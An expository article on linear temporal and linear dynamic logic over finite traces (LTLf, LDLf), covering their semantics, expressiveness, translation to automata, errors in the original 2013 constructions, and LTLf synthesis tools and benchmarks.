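# Temporal logic over finite traces: De Giacomo and Vardi on LTLf and LDLf

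## Why an agent's task is specified over a finite trace

Linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) is a formal language for describing how an execution that ends should unfold. It suits tasks such as washing the dishes and then drying them, or issuing a ticket only after the customer has paid. Its formulas are written exactly like those of linear temporal logic (LTL), an older logic that computer scientists designed for programs that run forever, but several common formulas change meaning when the execution is finite. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), De Giacomo and Vardi worked out the differences and proposed a stronger logic, LDLf, for the same kind of task.

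Giuseppe De Giacomo is a computer scientist who works on planning and reasoning about actions. He was at Sapienza University of Rome when the paper appeared and was later at the University of Oxford. Moshe Vardi, a logician and computer scientist at Rice University in Houston, helped develop the translation of temporal formulas into automata.

### Propositions, traces, automata and decision processes

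A proposition is a basic statement about the world that is true or false at each instant, such as "the door is open". Planning papers often call it a "fluent". A trace is a sequence of instants, each represented by the set of propositions true at it. For example, in the trace {r}, {}, {g}, {r}, a request r arrives at the first instant, nothing happens at the second, a grant g comes at the third, and a new request arrives at the fourth. A finite trace has a last instant, but nobody has to fix its length in advance. *Time to Reason* (2026) describes the traces of planning and process mining (the analysis of records of business activity) as finite but unbounded in this sense.

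A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace one instant at a time. It begins in a fixed state, changes state according to the propositions it reads, and accepts the trace if it ends in an accepting state. Two states are enough to check that every request gets a grant. The state "nothing pending" is accepting, and "request pending" is not. On the trace above, the automaton moves to "request pending", stays there, returns to "nothing pending" and then moves to "request pending" again, so it rejects the trace.

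A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard model of an agent acting under uncertainty. It consists of states, actions, rewards, and probabilities for the next state, and what happens next depends only on the current state and action. To connect an MDP with temporal formulas, researchers add a labelling function that lists the propositions true at each state and action, so that each run of the agent yields a trace. *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (2022) does this for tasks such as collecting wood, then a diamond and finally an axe. Its training episodes are finite, so they cannot show that an agent would obey an instruction like "never enter the lake" forever. The paper therefore counts the instruction as fulfilled if the episode ends without a violation, which adds a finite-trace reading to a logic defined over infinite traces.

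### From programs that never stop to tasks that end

*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) brought temporal logic into software verification. Earlier theories of correctness dealt with programs that start, compute an output from an input, and end. Amir Pnueli objected that these theories ignored operating systems and real-time programs, for which halting is "rather an abnormal situation". An operating system has no final output to check, so its correctness depends on how it responds to each request. Pnueli expressed this as a relation between two moments: whenever a request arrives, the system eventually grants it. Zohar Manna and Pnueli (1990) later described the role of such reactive systems as maintaining an ongoing interaction with their environment. An infinite trace is a natural model of such an interaction.

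Researchers in artificial intelligence then borrowed LTL for planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. LTL was a convenient way to state goals and preferences about the whole course of a plan. But a finite plan produces only a finite trace, as Bauer and Haslum pointed out in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* (2010). A common workaround was to pretend that the last state repeats forever and evaluate the formula on the resulting infinite trace.

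Business-process researchers were in a similar position, since they expect each booking or insurance claim to end. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, give the example of a ticket-booking process. A customer may pay at most once, must get the ticket after paying, must accept the regulations at some point if they pay, and cannot both collect the ticket and cancel.

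De Giacomo and Vardi noted in 2013 that the AI literature contained "little discussion" of how interpreting formulas over finite traces differs from interpreting them over infinite ones. Some agents have tasks that never end, and *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) extends the finite-trace approach to these tasks by using the finite prefixes of an infinite trace.

### How LTLf formulas get their meaning

LTLf formulas start from propositions and combine them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), X ("next") and U ("until"). Suppose a trace has instants 0 to n. De Giacomo and Vardi define truth at an instant i as follows:

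- A proposition p is true at i if the trace lists p there.
- ¬φ is true at i if φ is not, and φ ∧ ψ is true at i if both parts are.
- X φ is true at i if i < n and φ is true at i + 1.
- φ U ψ is true at i if ψ is true at some instant j with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ is true at every instant from i up to but not including j.

The abbreviations used most in practice are F φ ("eventually"), which stands for true U φ, and G φ ("always"), which stands for ¬F ¬φ. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at instant 0. Removing the upper limit n from the third and fourth clauses gives ordinary LTL.

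*Online Pareto-Optimal Decision-Making for Complex Tasks using Active Inference* (2024) uses the logic to express a household robot's task of washing the dishes and then drying them as F(wash ∧ F dry). Since F includes the present instant, a trace on which both happen at the same instant also satisfies the formula. A designer who wants drying strictly later has to write F(wash ∧ X F dry).

The limit i < n matters most for "next". The last instant has no next instant, so X φ is false there whatever φ is. X r and X ¬r are then both false, which never happens on an infinite trace. "Next" therefore has two forms. The strong form, X φ, means that there is a next instant and φ holds there. The weak form, written here as WX φ and equivalent to ¬X ¬φ, means that φ holds at the next instant if there is one. A rule such as "after an alarm, the door is locked at the next instant" must use one or the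 other. If the alarm sounds at the last instant, the rule is violated under the strong form but not under the weak form.

The same limit lets a formula refer to the end of the trace. The formula ¬X true, or *last* for short, is true exactly at the final instant. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki, 2022) shows that even the trivially true formulas differ between finite and infinite traces. "A last instant eventually comes" holds on every finite trace and on no infinite one, and the reverse is true of "there is always a next instant."

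### Recurrence and persistence collapse

The four-instant trace {r}, {}, {g}, {r} shows what else changes.

| Formula | On an infinite trace | On a finite trace | On {r}, {}, {g}, {r} |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(r → F g) | every request gets a grant, at once or later | the same, but the grant must come before the trace ends | false |
| GF r | r keeps recurring forever (recurrence) | r holds at the last instant | true |
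| FG r | from some point on, r always holds (persistence) | r holds at the last instant | true |

The first formula is false because the request at the fourth instant goes unanswered. The grant at the third instant answers only the first request.

On finite traces, GF r and FG r are equivalent because each is true exactly when r holds at the last instant. GF r requires F r to hold at every instant, including the last, and since no instant follows the last, r must hold there. Conversely, if r holds at the last instant, every instant has an r at or after it, so GF r is true. FG r requires r to hold from some instant until the end, so r must hold at the last instant, and holding there alone is enough. On an infinite trace where r holds only at every second instant, GF r is true and FG r is false.

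If someone writes GF *charging* to make a robot keep returning to its charger, the formula only requires, on a finite trace, that the robot be charging when the task ends. De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that nesting F and G directly inside each other adds nothing useful in LTLf, though nesting them through another connective still does, as in G(r → F g). In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024), Greenman, Prasad and colleagues tested people who already knew LTL and found that even experts made mistakes about LTLf.

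### A planning problem as one formula

LTLf can nevertheless describe a complete planning problem. De Giacomo and Vardi show this for STRIPS, a simple format in which each action has a precondition, a list of propositions it makes true and a list it makes false. They introduce a proposition A for each action, true at the instant the action leads to. X A therefore means that A is the next action. The formula for the whole problem joins these parts with "and":

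- Preconditions: G(X A → φ), where φ is the precondition of A. If A comes next, φ must be true now.
- Effects: G(X A → X ψ), where ψ lists what A makes true and what it makes false.
- What stays the same: G(X A → (p ↔ X p)) for every proposition p that A does not affect. Without this part, a door could open by itself while the robot is busy washing dishes.
- One action at a time: at every instant exactly one action proposition is true.
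- The initial situation, as a list of what is true and false at instant 0.
- The goal, as F *goal*.

A trace that satisfies the formula is a run of the planning domain that reaches the goal, so a plan exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable (true on at least one trace).

The encoding also shows that deciding whether an LTLf formula is satisfiable is at least as hard as STRIPS planning, because it turns any STRIPS problem into an LTLf formula with little computation. STRIPS planning is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input.

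LTLf satisfiability is also no harder than LTL satisfiability. For this direction, De Giacomo and Vardi translate an LTLf formula into an LTL formula with one extra proposition, Tail, which is true throughout the finite trace and false forever after. The translation changes X φ to X(Tail ∧ φ) and adds the same condition to the target of every "until", so that nothing after the end can help to satisfy the formula. LTL satisfiability was already known to be in PSPACE, so LTLf satisfiability is too, which makes it PSPACE-complete, like LTL satisfiability. This is a worst-case result, and many formulas are much easier.

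The formula that encodes a planning domain can require that the door was unlocked whenever the robot opens it, but it cannot express the converse, that the robot *could* open the door whenever it is unlocked. A formula is true or false of one trace, and a trace records only the actions the agent took. If the robot walks past an unlocked door, the trace is the same whether or not the robot could have opened it. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that this limit applies to linear-time formalisms in general, so a more expressive linear-time logic would not remove it.

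### When confusing the two readings is harmless

In 2014, *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, offered an explanation for how researchers could mix the finite and infinite readings for years when the two differ this much. It builds on an idea from the business-process literature, which is to extend the finite trace with an "end" event that repeats forever and make every other proposition false from then on. A formula is *insensitive to infiniteness* if, for every finite trace, it is true under the finite reading exactly when it is true of the extended trace under the infinite reading.

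Any reasoning tool for LTL can test this property by checking whether the formula and a translated version, in which events after the end do not count, agree on all infinite traces of the extended form. Combining insensitive formulas with "not" and "and" always gives another insensitive formula.

De Giacomo and colleagues applied the test to DECLARE, a widely used language of ready-made process constraints, and reported that 17 of 18 common patterns pass. For example, "every payment leads to a ticket" passes because no payment occurs after the end to require a new ticket, and no ticket appears there to satisfy an earlier payment. They also found that descriptions of action domains, including effects like those in the planning encoding, pass as long as some action occurs at every step. Most of the plan constraints in PDDL 3.0, a standard planning language, need only a small adjustment to pass.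 The formula G a fails because the infinite reading requires a to hold even after the end.

The exception among the 18 patterns forbids task b immediately after task a. The natural formula is G(a → X ¬b). (The paper prints an equivalence in place of the arrow, but its example works only with the arrow.) On a finite trace containing only a, the formula is false even though b never occurred, because X is the strong next and requires a next step. On the extended trace, the formula is true. Replacing X with the weak next solves the problem.

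The same mistake affects a pattern that the 2014 table lists as safe. "Alternate precedence" means that every b has an a before it, with no other b in between. The printed formula requires a next instant after every b, so the trace {a}, {b} violates it, while the extended trace satisfies it. In *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP*, Chiariello, Fionda and colleagues (2024) changed the formula to use the weak next to match its intended meaning, which also makes it insensitive. "Alternate succession" contains the same clause and needs the same repair. The general finding holds for most of the patterns, but the count of 17 is too high for the formulas as printed.

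Insensitivity makes it safe to reuse LTL tools only when the user also adds the condition that the trace ends. Some planning researchers had built an automaton for infinite traces, which accepts if it visits an accepting state infinitely often, and then used it unchanged on finite ones. De Giacomo and colleagues give a counterexample, a formula which requires that a occurs, every a is followed by a later b, every b is followed by a later a, and the two never occur together. An infinite trace can satisfy this by alternating forever. No finite trace can, because whichever of the two comes last is not followed by the other, yet this automaton still has accepting states. The formula is still insensitive, since no trace extended with "end" satisfies it either.

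## 2013: LDLf and the translation to automata

The collapse of GF and FG is one sign that LTLf expresses less than its users expected. In 2013, De Giacomo and Vardi determined exactly how much it can express by comparing it with first-order logic, regular expressions and automata, using theorems that others had proved decades earlier. They found that LTLf is less expressive than regular expressions and automata, so they designed LDLf (linear dynamic logic on finite traces) to match them.

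### What LTLf can and cannot express

A first-order formula about a trace uses variables that stand for instants. It can compare two instants (x < y), state that a proposition is true at one of them (r(x)), and quantify with "for every instant" (∀x) and "for some instant" (∃x). LTLf formulas translate into this language operator by operator. For example, G(r → F g) becomes

∀x (r(x) → ∃y (x ≤ y ∧ g(y))).

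The opposite direction, from any first-order formula to an equivalent LTLf formula, is much harder. De Giacomo and Vardi prove it using a 1980 theorem by Dov Gabbay, Pnueli and colleagues. LTLf and first-order logic therefore describe the same sets of finite traces.

A regular expression describes a set of traces as a pattern. Each basic symbol is a condition on one instant, ";" means "followed by", "+" means "or", and the star, "∗", means "repeated zero or more times". So true∗; g; true∗ matches every trace in which g occurs. A *star-free* expression cannot use the star but can use complement ("every trace that does not match"), which still allows some repetition. For example, p∗, which requires p at every instant, is the complement of true∗; ¬p; true∗. The true∗ in that expression is also star-free, because it is the complement of an expression that matches nothing. Star-free expressions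 have the same power as first-order logic, and so as LTLf. *Languages recognised by finite semigroups* (2020) presents these equivalences as a single theorem.

Full regular expressions can describe more properties than LTLf can. They have the same power as finite automata and as monadic second-order logic, which adds quantifiers over sets of instants to first-order logic. For example, no LTLf formula expresses "the trace has even length", but the regular expression (true; true)∗ does. In monadic second-order logic, the property becomes "some set of instants contains the first instant, contains exactly one of any two neighbouring instants, and does not contain the last".

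The reason is that LTLf cannot count modulo two. According to a theorem in *From Interpolating Formulas to Separating Languages and Back Again* (2025), a set of traces is star-free exactly when its smallest deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is *counter-free*, meaning that no input, read repeatedly, takes the machine around a loop of two or more states. The smallest DFA for even length has two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and switches between them at every instant, so it is not counter-free. *Algebraic Characterization of FO-definable Languages of Higher-Dimensional Automata* (2026) gives a single-letter example in which a∗ is star-free but (aa)∗ is not.

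Some patterns that look like counting are still within reach. If a door's log contains either "open" or "close" at each instant, never both, LTLf can require that the two alternate, starting with "open" and ending with "close":

open ∧ G(open → X close) ∧ G(close → WX open).

The current entry shows whose turn is next, so the formula does not need to count. The difficulty arises when the trace does not contain this information, as with a sensor that must be on at every second instant and may be on or off in between. Pierre Wolper had pointed out this kind of limit for LTL in 1983.

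### Why regular expressions were not enough

Regular expressions already have the expressive power that LTLf lacks, so a designer could write tasks in them. De Giacomo and Vardi considered them too low-level, mainly because they cannot directly express "not" and "and". For example, the LTLf encoding of a STRIPS planning problem joins many small rules with "and". Writing a single regular expression that enforces all of these rules is hard, even though each rule is easy to write alone.

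Adding complement and intersection to regular expressions would solve the notation problem but create a worse one, because deciding whether a star-free expression matches at least one trace is *nonelementary*. This means that no tower of exponentials of fixed height, such as 2^(2^n), bounds the running time. The usual way to complement an automaton is to make it deterministic first, which can make it exponentially larger. Combining the result with other patterns can make it nondeterministic again, so the next complement can cause another exponential increase. LTLf satisfiability is only PSPACE-complete even though LTLf describes the same sets of traces as star-free expressions, so some short star-free expressions must become enormous when translated into LTLf.

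LDLf avoids this by allowing "not" and "and" on formulas but excluding complement from the patterns inside them. Hardware designers had already found a similar mixture useful. De Giacomo and Vardi cite Intel's ForSpec and the standard language PSL, which add regular expressions to LTL over infinite traces.

### The syntax and meaning of LDLf

LDLf takes its notation from propositional dynamic logic, which Michael Fischer and Richard Ladner introduced in 1979 for reasoning about programs. Its formulas combine propositions with "not", "and" and two new operators:

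- ⟨ρ⟩φ means that some stretch matching ρ, starting now, ends at an instant where φ is true.
- [ρ]φ means that every stretch matching ρ, starting now, ends at an instant where φ is true. If there is no such stretch, [ρ]φ is true.

Here ρ is a path expression, a regular expression that may also contain tests. De Giacomo and Vardi define when ρ matches the stretch from instant i to instant j:

- A propositional condition θ matches from i to i + 1 if θ is true at i.
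- A test φ? matches from i to i if φ is true at i. It checks a formula without moving forward.
- ρ₁ + ρ₂ matches if either part does.
- ρ₁; ρ₂ matches if ρ₁ leads from i to some instant k and ρ₂ leads from k to j.
- ρ∗ matches if zero or more repetitions of ρ lead from i to j.

All these instants must lie within the trace. A condition θ must hold at the instant a step leaves, not the one it arrives at.

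The operators of LTLf are then special cases:

| LTLf | LDLf |
|---|---|
| X φ | ⟨true⟩φ |
| WX φ | [true]φ |
| F φ | ⟨true∗⟩φ |
| G φ | [true∗]φ |
| φ U ψ | ⟨(φ?; true)∗⟩ψ |
| last | [true]false |

The path expression for "until" repeatedly checks that φ holds and takes one step. De Giacomo and Vardi originally wrote ⟨φ∗⟩ψ, which is well formed only when φ contains no temporal operators. The version in the table comes from their 2015 paper.

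The LDLf formula ⟨true; (true; true)∗⟩last expresses that a trace has even length. On a trace of length 1, it is false because the first "true" would have to lead to instant 1, which does not exist. On a trace of length 2, it is true because the first "true" leads to instant 1, which is the last, and the pair can be repeated zero times. On a trace of length 3, it is false because instant 1 is not the last, and another pair of steps would lead to instant 3, beyond the end.

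Path expressions can also describe small programs. In the course slides *Linear Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, which are based on De Giacomo's, Patrizi writes "if φ then a else b" as (φ?; a) + (¬φ?; b) and "while φ do a" as (φ?; a)∗; ¬φ?. In *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces*, Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017) give the example of a robot that needs permission before entering a restricted area. Their path expression repeats a block in which the robot stays outside, gets permission and then enters, so each entry needs a new permission. They note that expressing this requirement in LTLf is not immediate.

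### From a formula to an automaton

De Giacomo and Vardi reason about LDLf by turning each formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it. They first push every "not" inwards until it applies only to single propositions, using equivalences such as ¬⟨ρ⟩φ = [ρ]¬φ. The parts of the resulting formula become the states of the automaton. For each part, a rule looks at the propositions true now and works out what must hold from the next instant on. The main rules, in their corrected 2015 form, are:

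| Formula that must hold now | What it requires |
|---|---|
| p | success if p is true now, failure otherwise |
| φ ∧ ψ | what φ requires and what ψ requires |
| φ ∨ ψ | what φ requires or what ψ requires |
| ⟨θ⟩φ | φ from the next instant on, if θ is true now and a next instant exists; failure otherwise |
| [θ]φ | φ from the next instant on, if θ is true now and a next instant exists; success otherwise |
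| ⟨ψ?⟩φ | what ψ requires and what φ requires |
| ⟨ρ₁ + ρ₂⟩φ | what ⟨ρ₁⟩φ requires or what ⟨ρ₂⟩φ requires |
| ⟨ρ₁; ρ₂⟩φ | what ⟨ρ₁⟩⟨ρ₂⟩φ requires |
| ⟨ρ∗⟩φ | what φ requires or what ⟨ρ⟩⟨ρ∗⟩φ requires |

The remaining rules for [ρ]φ follow the same scheme with "and" and "or" exchanged.

The result is an alternating automaton. Where a rule gives "or", at least one continuation must succeed, and where it gives "and", all of them must. The number of states grows only linearly with the length of the formula, because "and" requires no extra states.

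An alternating automaton can have many requirements open at once. Treating each possible set of open requirements as a single state turns it into an ordinary nondeterministic automaton (NFA). A formula with n parts has up to 2^n such sets, so the NFA can be exponentially larger than the formula. It is nondeterministic because an "or" leaves a choice. A deterministic automaton (DFA) must follow all the choices in parallel, so each of its states is a set of NFA states, which in the worst case makes the DFA doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

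The request-and-grant formula stays small. Let R stand for G(r → F g), so that the list of open requirements starts as {R}. At each instant R requires that r be false or F g be true, and also that R hold again from the next instant on. F g requires g now, or F g from the next instant on. This gives two lists:

- In {R}, an instant with r and without g leads to {R, F g}. Any other instant leads back to {R}.
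- In {R, F g}, an instant with g leads to {R}. An instant without g leads back to {R, F g}.

If the trace ends in {R}, the automaton accepts, since "always" makes no demands beyond the last instant. If it ends in {R, F g}, the automaton rejects, since a grant is still missing. These two lists are the states "nothing pending" and "request pending" of the hand-made automaton described earlier. (The full construction also has a separate starting state, because it assumes that every trace has at least one instant.)

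A formula that depends on the distance to the end can need a far larger DFA. F(p ∧ X X X last) means that p was true at the fourth instant from the end. An NFA can guess which instant that is and then check. Because the trace could end at any instant, a DFA must keep track of p's value at each of the latest four instants, which takes 16 states. Each further X doubles the number of states. Brafman and colleagues, citing earlier work by Deian Tabakov and Vardi, report that the DFA is manageable in most cases despite the doubly exponential bound. Formulas of the later logic PPLTL, which describe the trace backwards from the latest instant, need at most a singly exponential DFA.

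### Checking satisfiability without building the automaton

A formula is satisfiable if its NFA accepts at least one trace. The NFA can have exponentially many states, but a program can search it without storing it. The program keeps only the current list of open requirements. At each step it guesses which propositions are true at the next instant, uses the rules to compute a possible next list, and discards the old one. If it reaches the empty list, the formula is satisfiable. Each list takes polynomial space, and by a theorem of Walter Savitch, a systematic search can replace the guessing and still use polynomial space.

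LDLf satisfiability is therefore in PSPACE. It is also PSPACE-hard, because every LTLf formula translates into LDLf in linear time and LTLf satisfiability is PSPACE-hard. LDLf is more expressive than LTLf, but satisfiability has the same worst-case complexity for both. The same method can verify that every run of a given system satisfies a formula, by searching for a run that satisfies the formula's negation. The time this search takes grows polynomially with the size of the system but can grow exponentially with the size of the formula.

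A DFA is also useful while a trace is still in progress. De Giacomo and colleagues (2020) distinguish four verdicts for monitoring a business process: a constraint can be temporarily satisfied, permanently satisfied, temporarily violated, or permanently violated. A pending request temporarily violates G(r → F g) because a grant can still arrive. F g is permanently satisfied once g occurs.

They argue that this kind of monitoring needs LDLf because LTLf cannot in general describe the prefixes of traces that satisfy an LTLf formula, but in fact it can. The formula's DFA recognises those prefixes if every state that can reach an accepting state is made accepting too. The transitions stay the same, so a counter-free DFA remains counter-free, and some LTLf formula therefore describes the prefixes. LDLf's advantage is convenience, since it can use the regular expression for the prefixes directly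 inside a formula.

### Two errors at the final instant

Two definitions in the 2013 paper are wrong at the end of a trace. One is the translation of a regular expression ρ into ⟨ρ⟩last. A path expression finishes one position after the last instant it has checked, but *last* is true at the final instant, so the translation is off by one. On a trace of length 2, (true; true)∗ can stay at instant 0, which is not the last, or lead to instant 2, which does not exist. ⟨(true; true)∗⟩last therefore rejects traces of even length. It also accepts a trace of length 1, because zero repetitions end at the last instant.

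De Giacomo and Vardi fixed this in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* (2015) by appending to every trace an extra instant where a special proposition, end, holds. The translation becomes ⟨ρ⟩(last ∧ end), and ρ describes everything before the extra instant. On a trace of length 2, (true; true)∗ now leads to instant 2, where end holds.

De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues had already found another solution in *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014). They also evaluate formulas at the empty position just after the trace, use "end" as a formula true only there, and translate ρ as ⟨ρ⟩end. This changes the meaning of other formulas. In the 2020 version of this work, [true]false means that the trace is over, not that the current instant is the last. ⟨true⟩φ can also step past the last instant, so De Giacomo and colleagues add "and not end" when they translate X, F and U.

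The other error is in the automaton rule for [θ]φ. The 2013 rule requires φ from the next instant on whenever θ is true now, without checking whether a next instant exists. For example, [true]A is true on a trace with one instant, because there is no next instant at which A could fail. But the automaton moves to the state A, has nothing left to read, and rejects because it has no accepting states. The error also affects every formula of the form G φ. These translate into [true∗]φ, which always leaves a requirement for the next instant, so under the printed rule the automaton would reject every trace. The 2015 rule, shown in the table above, first checks whether the current instant is the last.

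The main theorems remain true after both corrections. LDLf still has the full power of regular expressions. The repaired rule uses the same states as before, so the size bounds and PSPACE-completeness also hold.

### Loops that read nothing

A different problem remained in the rule for the star. Smith and Vardi (2021), in *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, observed that the 2013 construction never finishes if a star applies to an expression that can match without reading any instant. The simplest example is (true∗)∗. Under this rule, computing what ⟨(true∗)∗⟩φ requires involves computing what ⟨true∗⟩⟨(true∗)∗⟩φ requires. Because the inner star may repeat zero times, this leads back to ⟨(true∗)∗⟩φ at the same instant, and so on forever. De Giacomo and Vardi had made an exception for expressions that consist only of tests, such as (p?)∗, but it does not cover this case.

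Formulas like this can arise naturally from programs. The body of the loop "while the shop is open, if a customer is waiting, serve them" does nothing when no customer is waiting, so the body's path expression can match without reading an instant.

Smith and Vardi address this with Automata LDLf, a variant that replaces the path expressions with small nondeterministic automata. They translate its formulas into an alternating automaton that may stay at the same instant or move backwards. A loop that never makes progress becomes an infinite branch of the run. Such a branch counts as failure for ⟨ρ⟩φ, because the automaton never finds the required stretch, and as success for [ρ]φ, because no stretch has violated the condition. The equivalent NFA has at most 2^O(n²) states for a formula of length n, and satisfiability is again PSPACE-complete. Standard algorithms turn any regular expression into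 an automaton, so the method covers every LDLf formula. Moving backwards also lets Automata LDLf refer directly to the past.

Brafman and colleagues published a simpler repair of the 2013 construction four years before Smith and Vardi described that construction as the only published one for LDLf. When they unfold ⟨ρ∗⟩φ, they put a temporary marker in place of the repeated formula. If the unfolding returns to the marker before reading an instant, the marker counts as false, because a repetition that reads nothing makes no progress. Once the automaton has read an instant, the marker turns back into the formula. For [ρ∗]φ, the marker counts as true instead. With this change, the original construction also terminates on (true∗)∗.

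## From 2015: strategies and rewards computed from formulas

A DFA can check whether a finished trace satisfies a formula, but an agent has to act while the trace is still growing, and it controls only part of what happens. In 2015, De Giacomo and Vardi showed how to compute a strategy that makes an LTLf or LDLf formula true whatever the rest of the world does. This task is called reactive synthesis.

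### A game on the automaton

De Giacomo and Vardi divide the propositions between two players. The environment controls some of them, such as a request r, and the agent controls the others, such as a grant g. In each round both players set their propositions, and the result becomes the next instant of the trace. A strategy specifies what the agent sets after each possible history of the environment's choices. Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool*, define a strategy as winning if, for every infinite sequence of environment choices, some finite prefix of the resulting trace satisfies the formula, at which point the agent can stop.

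The formula's DFA serves as the board of the game. Each round moves the DFA to its next state, and the agent wins on reaching an accepting one. To find out whether the agent can force a win, De Giacomo and Vardi work backwards:

- Win₀ is the set of accepting states.
- Winᵢ₊₁ is Winᵢ together with every state from which the agent has a choice that leads into Winᵢ whatever the environment chooses.

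In symbols, Winᵢ₊₁ = Winᵢ ∪ {s : ∃Y ∀X δ(s, (X, Y)) ∈ Winᵢ}, where Y is the agent's choice, X is the environment's, and δ(s, (X, Y)) is the DFA's next state. The DFA has finitely many states, so the sets eventually stop growing and reach a fixpoint, Win. The agent can enforce the formula exactly when the DFA's starting state is in Win.

In the DFA for G(r → F g), Win₀ contains only the state "nothing pending". The agent can reach it from "request pending" or the starting state by setting g, whether or not r arrives. Win₁ therefore contains all three states, and the agent can enforce the formula in one round.

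By contrast, the agent cannot enforce F r. The formula's DFA starts in "no request yet" and accepts in "request seen", so Win₀ contains only "request seen". From "no request yet", the environment can keep r false whatever the agent does with g, so Win₁ is the same as Win₀ and excludes the starting state. The formula is still satisfiable, since some traces contain a request, but the agent needs the environment's cooperation to produce one.

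The stages also yield the strategy. In a state added to Win at stage i + 1, the agent makes a choice that leads into Winᵢ, so every round brings it closer to an accepting state. Staying inside Win is not enough. For example, F(g ∧ X ¬g) requires the agent to issue a grant and withdraw it at the next instant. An agent that always leaves g false keeps the DFA in its starting state, which is in Win, but never wins. The state "grant just issued" is added at stage 1 and the starting state at stage 2, so the strategy is to make g true and then false at the next instant.

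The 2015 paper is inconsistent about who moves first in a round. Its definition of a strategy lets the agent see the environment's current choice, but its calculation uses ∃Y ∀X, which makes the agent choose without seeing it. This matters for r ↔ g, which requires a grant at the first instant exactly when there is a request. An agent that sees r can copy it, but an agent that moves first may guess wrong. The calculation is correct if the agent moves first, but should use ∀X ∃Y if the agent moves second. Duret-Lutz and colleagues support both orders, which they call Moore and Mealy semantics.

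Planning with uncertain outcomes is a special case of this game, in which the agent controls the actions and the environment controls everything else. De Giacomo and Vardi join the description of the domain and the goal with "and". Taken literally, this lets the environment defeat every plan by breaking the domain's rules, for instance by starting with the door open when it should be closed. The environment's rules must instead be the premise of an implication, so that the agent has to reach the goal only if the environment follows them. De Giacomo, Hagemeier and colleagues (2026) use such an implication in *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations*.

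### The same worst case as LTL, with simpler automata

Synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete for both LTLf and LDLf, which means that even the best algorithms take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case. Both exponentials come from building the DFA, and solving the game takes time linear in the number of DFA states. In ordinary planning with a goal to reach, the domain's rules already give a deterministic automaton, so there is no exponential blowup from determinization.

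Pnueli and Roni Rosner had shown in 1989 that LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete as well. Finite traces therefore bring no advantage in the worst case, but they make determinization much simpler in practice. The standard subset construction is enough, and it produces a DFA whose states are sets of NFA states. Every DFA also has a unique smallest equivalent, which programs can compute efficiently.

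On infinite traces, the usual automaton is a Büchi automaton, which accepts if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. A set of possible current states does not record which of the possible runs keep returning to accepting states. Some Büchi automata have no deterministic Büchi equivalent, so determinization has to produce a more complicated kind of automaton, and the game on it is harder to solve.

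De Giacomo and Vardi wrote in 2015 that this step had no good algorithms and that virtually no LTL synthesis tools existed. That assessment is now out of date. In *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026), Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues report that the leading LTL tools, Strix and SemML, avoid the difficulty by first rewriting the formula as a combination of simpler ones that are easy to turn into deterministic automata.

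### How well the tools perform

The first LTLf synthesis tool was Syft, from *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* (2017). Experience with Syft showed that the main bottleneck was building the DFA, not solving the game. Part of the problem is that every DFA state needs a transition for each possible instant, and with 20 propositions there are 2^20 instants, about a million. Syft and many later tools store these transitions in multi-terminal binary decision diagrams (MTBDDs). An MTBDD tests one proposition at a time until it reaches the next state, and DFA states share the parts of their diagrams that are identical.

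Duret-Lutz and colleagues translate LTLf formulas directly into these diagrams and play the game on them, one proposition at a time. Their tool, ltlfsynt, solves the game while it builds the DFA, so it can stop as soon as the winner is determined. They compared it with seven other tools on specifications from SyntComp, the annual synthesis competition, after removing duplicates and some specifications that were too large for any tool. Each task had a limit of 15 minutes and 4 GB of memory.

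ltlfsynt solved more tasks than any of its rivals, which included the top three LTLf tools of the 2023 and 2024 competitions. This held even when its developers switched off the preprocessing that the other tools lack. It then won the 2025 competition, according to the slides by Duret-Lutz, Fried and colleagues, in *Reactive Synthesis using MTBDDs*. The published test measured only how fast the tools decide whether a winning strategy exists. Extracting the strategy was a preliminary feature of ltlfsynt, and the paper did not evaluate it.

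*A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) reports that a different tool, Cosy, performed best overall in the paper's own comparison. Cosy works on parts of a specification and then combines the results. On specifications that required combining, Cosy's two variants solved 554 and 559 cases. Weinhuber and colleagues write that LTLf synthesis is reaching the performance of model checking, which industry already uses to verify finished designs. The ltlfsynt benchmark they cite does not establish this, because it compares LTLf tools only with one another.

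Two papers from 2026 drop the assumption that the agent has a single goal that it knows from the start and can fully enforce. In *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026), new goals arrive during execution. The agent works out what remains of the old goal and adds the new one. After an unanswered request, for example, what remains of G(r → F g) is F g ∧ G(r → F g). The remainder can be exponentially longer than the original formula, but it corresponds to a state that the original formula's DFA already has, so the problem stays 2EXPTIME-complete.

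*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) takes specifications that no strategy can fully enforce and computes strategies that enforce as much of them as possible. Its four methods each solved between 1,005 and 1,060 of 1,145 such benchmarks, with a limit of 300 seconds per benchmark. In 30 cases, the tool ran out of time while building the DFAs for individual parts of the specification.

### Agents that never stop

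Many agents, such as lift controllers, should run indefinitely and so have no final instant. In the game for G(r → F g), the agent wins by issuing one grant and stopping before the next request. This strategy is acceptable for a task that ends but useless for a lift. Critics can fairly object that finite-trace synthesis avoids the hard part of LTL by leaving out the agents that need it.

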